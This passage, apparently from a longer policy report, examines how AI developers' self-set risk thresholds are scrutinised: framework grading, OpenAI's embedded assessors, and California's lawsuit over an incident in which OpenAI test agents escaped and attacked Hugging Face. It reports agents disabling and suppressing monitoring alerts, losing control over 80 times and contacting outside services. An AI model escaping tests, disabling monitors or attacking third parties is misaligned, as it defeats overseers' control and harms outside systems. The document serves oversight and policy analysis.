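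A law that only enforces a company's own promises can also encourage companies to make vague promises. Suppose one developer promises to stop any test in which agents contact each other without permission, and another promises to take "appropriate measures". Agents then do this in tests at both companies, and neither company stops its test. The first has broken its framework and could owe \$1 million. The second can argue that it took an appropriate measure by watching the agents closely. Lawyers at the first company would probably advise it to make its next framework less specific. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation under SB 53 is legally unclear, which gives companies another reason to be careful about what they promise.

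People who would leave thresholds to developers reply that nobody yet knows how to set a good one. As Jackson and colleagues observe, no authoritative set of thresholds exists, and the ones governments have proposed are vague or very general. A legislature that chose a number now might make it far too strict or too lax, and companies might treat everything below it as safe. Developers know their models better than legislators do and can revise a framework within weeks.

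The AI Act's compute threshold supports this argument. The code's drafters expected the rules for systemic risk to apply to between 5 and 15 companies, but they warned in 2025 that hundreds of models might exceed $10^{25}$ operations within a few years, many of them far from the frontier. A legal threshold for hacking ability could become outdated even faster. Regular revision would help. California requires its Department of Technology to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but adopting them takes another law.

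Requiring companies to state a threshold in advance has some value even if they choose it themselves. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that the EU code prevents developers from adjusting their tolerance just before a release, because they have to define their tiers beforehand. This protection is weaker in California, where a developer has 30 days to publish a material change to its framework and the reasons for it. It could therefore relax a threshold, release a model and explain the change weeks later. A rule that changes don't apply to models already in testing would close this gap.

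Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) neither sets a legal threshold nor requires developers to publish one. NIST's second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, issued in January 2025, recommends that developers anticipate how people could misuse a model, plan how to manage the risk, measure it, and make sure it is under control before release. These steps resemble the EU code's, but they are voluntary and concern misuse, so they offer little help with an agent that escapes on its own. SB 53 could give such guidance some influence because it requires developers to describe how they incorporate national standards. OpenAI's governance framework cites NIST's more general AI Risk Management Framework but not the misuse guidance.

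The two sides are partly arguing about different decisions. One is what probability of disaster to allow, which depends on what the public will accept, and a company has no special authority to decide that. Developers are better placed to propose an answer to the other, technical question of which capabilities would raise the probability to that level. A law could therefore set the limit on harm, including a maximum probability, which California's definition lacks, and require each developer to justify capability tiers that keep the risk below that limit. A regulator would need the power to reject a poor justification.

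The objection about weak estimates applies to this plan too, because a developer could choose assumptions that make its model look safe. But legislators can demand a plausible range and a margin, or require mitigations for each tier, before precise estimates exist. They can also describe attackers precisely. The EU code requires developers to protect their models from thieves comparable to a group of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. That description is more precise than almost any description of an attacker in the developers' own cyber thresholds.

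The EU comes closest to this arrangement, because the AI Office sees the full justification and can order changes. However, the code sets no common limit on harm that the Office can use to judge the justification. Until the Office rejects a developer's tiers, or accepts them and publishes its reasons, companies can't be sure how much risk the EU considers acceptable.

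## Outside scrutiny of published thresholds

When regulators let developers choose their own thresholds, outsiders have to check whether the thresholds are good and whether the developers keep to them. Researchers have graded the published frameworks, OpenAI has agreed to let four organisations study its models from inside the company, and California has sued OpenAI. The lawsuit could have the largest consequences, but it seems to depend least on the published thresholds.

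### Grading the documents

Anyone can grade a published framework. In a December 2025 study of twelve developers, Stelling and colleagues gave 780 scores, one for each developer on each criterion. They published the relevant quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for every score, so a developer that disagrees can say exactly why.

Cohere had the lowest overall score, at 8%. The study also calculates a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary developer that matched the best real one on each criterion. The overall peer ceiling is 54%, three times the median.

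| Part of the framework | What the criteria look for | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Classifying known risks, searching for unknown ones and modelling how they cause harm | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Stating the most risk the company will accept and turning it into measurable thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Specifying mitigations in advance and checking that they keep working | 21% | 54% |
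| Risk governance | Saying who decides, who can challenge them and who audits the result | 20% | 75% |

The peer ceiling helps answer companies that call stricter commitments impractical, because at least one competitor has already made each of them. The ceiling is lowest for risk analysis, which includes setting thresholds. A developer that copied all the best wording in the industry would still score only 39% in that category.

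To score well on thresholds, a framework must pair a measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard for safeguards. An invented example is "if an agent completes this attack in more than 40% of attempts, our safeguards must stop nine attackers in ten". Real frameworks tend to be weaker on the safeguard standard. Companies often promise to develop mitigations later instead of specifying them, and use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. It is often unclear who could veto a decision, and seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit.

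Most developers also scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks, and for loss of control they mainly described open research questions instead of mitigations. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in a way OpenAI's threat models had not covered. So outsiders had found a real weakness by reading the documents, but they had no power to make anyone fix it.

A score for a document can't show how a company behaves. A developer could promise regular audits, score well and never hire an auditor, while a careful developer that writes little down would score badly. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that scoring involves judgement. The criteria follow a risk management framework whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also co-wrote the study, so a grader with different priorities might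 rank the companies differently. Grades also go out of date quickly. Anthropic, which had the highest score in December, replaced its mandatory pause in February.

### Whether criticism has changed a framework

It is hard to find a framework that a developer clearly changed because of outside criticism. OpenAI's review before internal deployment came after advice from the Future of Life Institute, but the Hugging Face attack happened in the same month as the advice and is the more likely cause. Meta loosened its "uniquely enable" test three months after Jackson and colleagues criticised its cyber threshold, but the timing may be a coincidence.

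The best-documented case, a small one, is METR's (2025) review of how OpenAI had tested gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. METR recommended that OpenAI give clear criteria for its Preparedness thresholds. OpenAI published a list of the recommendations it had applied, with reasons. METR's review originally discussed OpenAI's follow-up by citing differences between an early draft of OpenAI's paper and the published version, but OpenAI asked METR to remove this because it considers drafts confidential. METR says its conclusions didn't change, but readers lost some of the best evidence of the recommendations' effect. OpenAI's framework still had no clearer criteria when the company released Astra.

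Stelling and colleagues found that some developers had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. When a developer keeps a change log with reasons, as Anthropic does, critics can dispute those reasons instead of having to compare versions line by line and guess why a sentence was removed.

### Four assessors inside OpenAI

Finding out what a company actually does requires access to its models, records and staff. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that in September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Ten days after Altman's promise, OpenAI published four areas it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle was that companies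 should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them, which is sensible for a security flaw if the delay has a limit.

OpenAI named its assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table combines descriptions of their work from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* with terms that the assessors and journalists have reported.

| Assessor | What it will study | What it can see |
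|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, including unreleased ones, training data, flagged behaviour and records of interventions |
| Goodfire | Models during training, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, without further detail |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Access to be agreed with OpenAI |
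| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, their raw chains of thought, selected tests, past transcripts and safety case documents |

None of these tasks is to check whether OpenAI applied its published thresholds correctly. The assessors may find relevant evidence, such as a monitor that misses sabotage, but nobody is assigned to decide whether Astra's safeguards met a Critical standard, or what that standard was.

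Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public terms for an outside assessment. Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve each team member, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The team can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

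METR also takes no compensation for its assessments, according to *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies have given it model access and free usage. Refusing payment removes one source of pressure, but an assessor still needs the company's permission for further access. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce will be writing its first report while negotiating access for the second. METR has assessed models such as DeepSeek-R1 without company involvement, but only because the developers had released the weights.

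Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it before publication and can ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will study at least one. This is a serious restriction, because an internal model caused most of the damage in July.

The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The board can reverse management's decisions, so this gets the findings to someone with authority, though not to anyone outside OpenAI. Transluce will also publish a list of what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. The list may help readers judge the report, because they will know what Transluce couldn't examine.

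Apollo has six people working at OpenAI for four months and plans two reports. Under terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Goodfire will publish its findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to a consultant's than an auditor's.

Companies commonly review outside findings. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared tests that developers arranged before release and recorded cases in which evaluators could publish only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted their text. The company also published its own summary of the results. The new agreements let assessors see more, but the company still has some influence over what the public learns.

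### How independent the assessors are

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide so much of what the assessors may investigate, or set different terms for each of them. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the criticism rests on terms that OpenAI and the assessors published. For example, OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work would be "less expansive" than the assessment METR had proposed in October.

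Access to employees may matter more than access to models. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, as reported in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance, so an employee with a complaint about management would probably not contact Apollo.

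The warnings that OpenAI's staff missed before the July attack support Von Arx's argument. An assessor who could read staff messages might have come across the warnings, while one who received only selected models and documents would have had to know what to ask for.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list and can request official statements about things they learn informally. It also said the programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September.

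Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, because OpenAI made them voluntarily and the assessors are credible, but concludes that they don't fulfil Altman's promise. This seems right, since Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Altman's promise was easier to check than most safety commitments because people know roughly what an employee can see, so critics could identify the shortfall within a day.

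Anthropic made the pledge first but does not appear to have announced signed agreements of this kind by the end of November. METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 in partnership with Anthropic in September. Assessing one model is useful but much narrower than letting outsiders watch how the company works.

### California's lawsuit

On the day OpenAI named its assessors, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court. He had announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and served a subpoena in late September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A subpoena compels a company to hand over information, a power that graders and invited assessors lack.

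The state claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that unreasonably harms or endangers many people at once. It also claims that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment with safeguards removed, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that OpenAI misled people by assuring them that its tests were under strict control and constant oversight.

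The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The number is hard to interpret on its own. A loss of control might be anything from an agent querying an outside chatbot, as one did in September, to the break-in at Hugging Face. Eighty failures in a thousand tests would be much more alarming than eighty in ten million. The state says it can't fully establish what happened because OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office.

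Some of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta cites the company's October report that agents used inside OpenAI could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites a research report from a month later that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

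The state wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and to make the company give up profits from the conduct at issue. The changes include better monitoring and secure testing environments, according to Bonk (2026), in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. The state also seeks civil penalties of \$2,500 per violation. The total would depend mostly on how a court counted violations. Counting each of 80 incidents as one violation would give \$200,000, while counting each of a million customers who had read a misleading assurance would give \$2.5 billion. For a company of OpenAI's size, though, a court order about how it runs its tests could well be a bigger constraint than the penalties.

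OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified, in a statement to CBS News quoted in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He said the company had worked since July to understand and address misaligned behaviour, including by publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening safeguards.

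The fact that other laboratories have had similar incidents is a weak answer to the nuisance claim, because a danger to the public doesn't shrink when several companies create it. It is an even weaker answer to the deception claim, which depends on whether OpenAI's statements matched its own conduct. The improvements since July are more relevant to what a court should order now than to whether OpenAI broke the law before then.

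The state does not appear to be suing to enforce a published threshold. The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and a nuisance provision of the Civil Code, not SB 53. In the introduction, the state accuses OpenAI of breaking "its own internal policies" but doesn't identify the Preparedness Framework as one of them. The state might still use SB 53 indirectly, since breaking another law can count as an unlawful business practice.

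Bonta had good reasons to choose broader claims. OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 mostly covers released models, and its wording leaves a lot open to dispute. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can rely on any misleading statement to the public, including a blog post. The nuisance claim doesn't require the state to show that OpenAI promised anything.

### Whether publication creates accountability

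Supporters of published thresholds expect outsiders to hold companies to what the companies have written. That only works if the wording is precise enough to tell whether a company has breached it, outsiders have evidence of what the company did, and someone who finds a breach can act on it.

Vague wording is often the first obstacle to outside scrutiny. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, both sides could cite the same entry in OpenAI's framework. Governments can have the same trouble with promises they negotiate themselves. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, California Attorney General Bonta announced concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). It would be hard to prove that a company had broken a promise in those words, since it could always point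 to something it had done for safety.

Evidence about the July attack came from Hugging Face's logs, OpenAI's reports and METR's investigation. The figure of 80 incidents came from OpenAI's dealings with the state. Nobody could have learned about the attack or the number of incidents from the published framework. The people with the best evidence also tend to have the least power to act on it. Assessors can see internal records but can only report and raise concerns, while graders can do little more than embarrass a company.

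California has the power to act against OpenAI and at least some of the evidence. If it wins without relying on a threshold, the case will show that general law can hold a developer accountable, but not that publishing thresholds does. Publication still helped the state, because its deception claim depends on comparing OpenAI's public assurances with the company's conduct.

Liability for published promises gives companies a reason to keep them vague, but it can't explain most of the vagueness so far, because when developers wrote the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded, SB 53 could not yet penalise them for breaking one. Developers also have an honest reason to keep the wording flexible, since they don't know what their next model will be able to do.

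California's suit also suggests that vagueness offers limited protection. The state is challenging general assurances about strong monitoring and secure testing, which it calls deceptive because they were so reassuring. If OpenAI had written in June that it monitored most training runs but not its cyber evaluations, the statement would have been hard to call deceptive because it was specific and true, and it would have shown readers where the gap was. Liability for deception discourages companies from making specific promises about the future, but it should encourage them to describe their current practices accurately. A law can counter the effect on promises by requiring certain ones, such as a condition for halting a test, so that a company gains nothing by leaving them out.

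Liability may discourage developers from being candid. OpenAI published its findings about agents that disabled monitoring, and six weeks later they were part of a case against it. Another developer might decide not to investigate such behaviour, or not to write about it. Aviation regulators deal with this partly by protecting people who report certain safety problems promptly. AI regulators could similarly reduce penalties for incidents that a developer reports early and in full, but not for those it hides.

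Companies also have good reasons to keep some details secret, such as the exact pattern that triggers an account ban. If details of how a monitor works ended up in a future model's training data, they could help that model evade the monitor.

Most of the information outsiders need to check a threshold would not help a criminal, for example that a company tolerates \$100 million of added loss, that safeguards must stop two thirds of attackers, or that a named executive approved an exception. A developer can publish the limit, the rule and the decision, and give the attack details to assessors who confirm whether the results support the decision. But the assessors would then need permission to publish their verdict even when it is unfavourable and the model is internal. Transluce does not have that permission.
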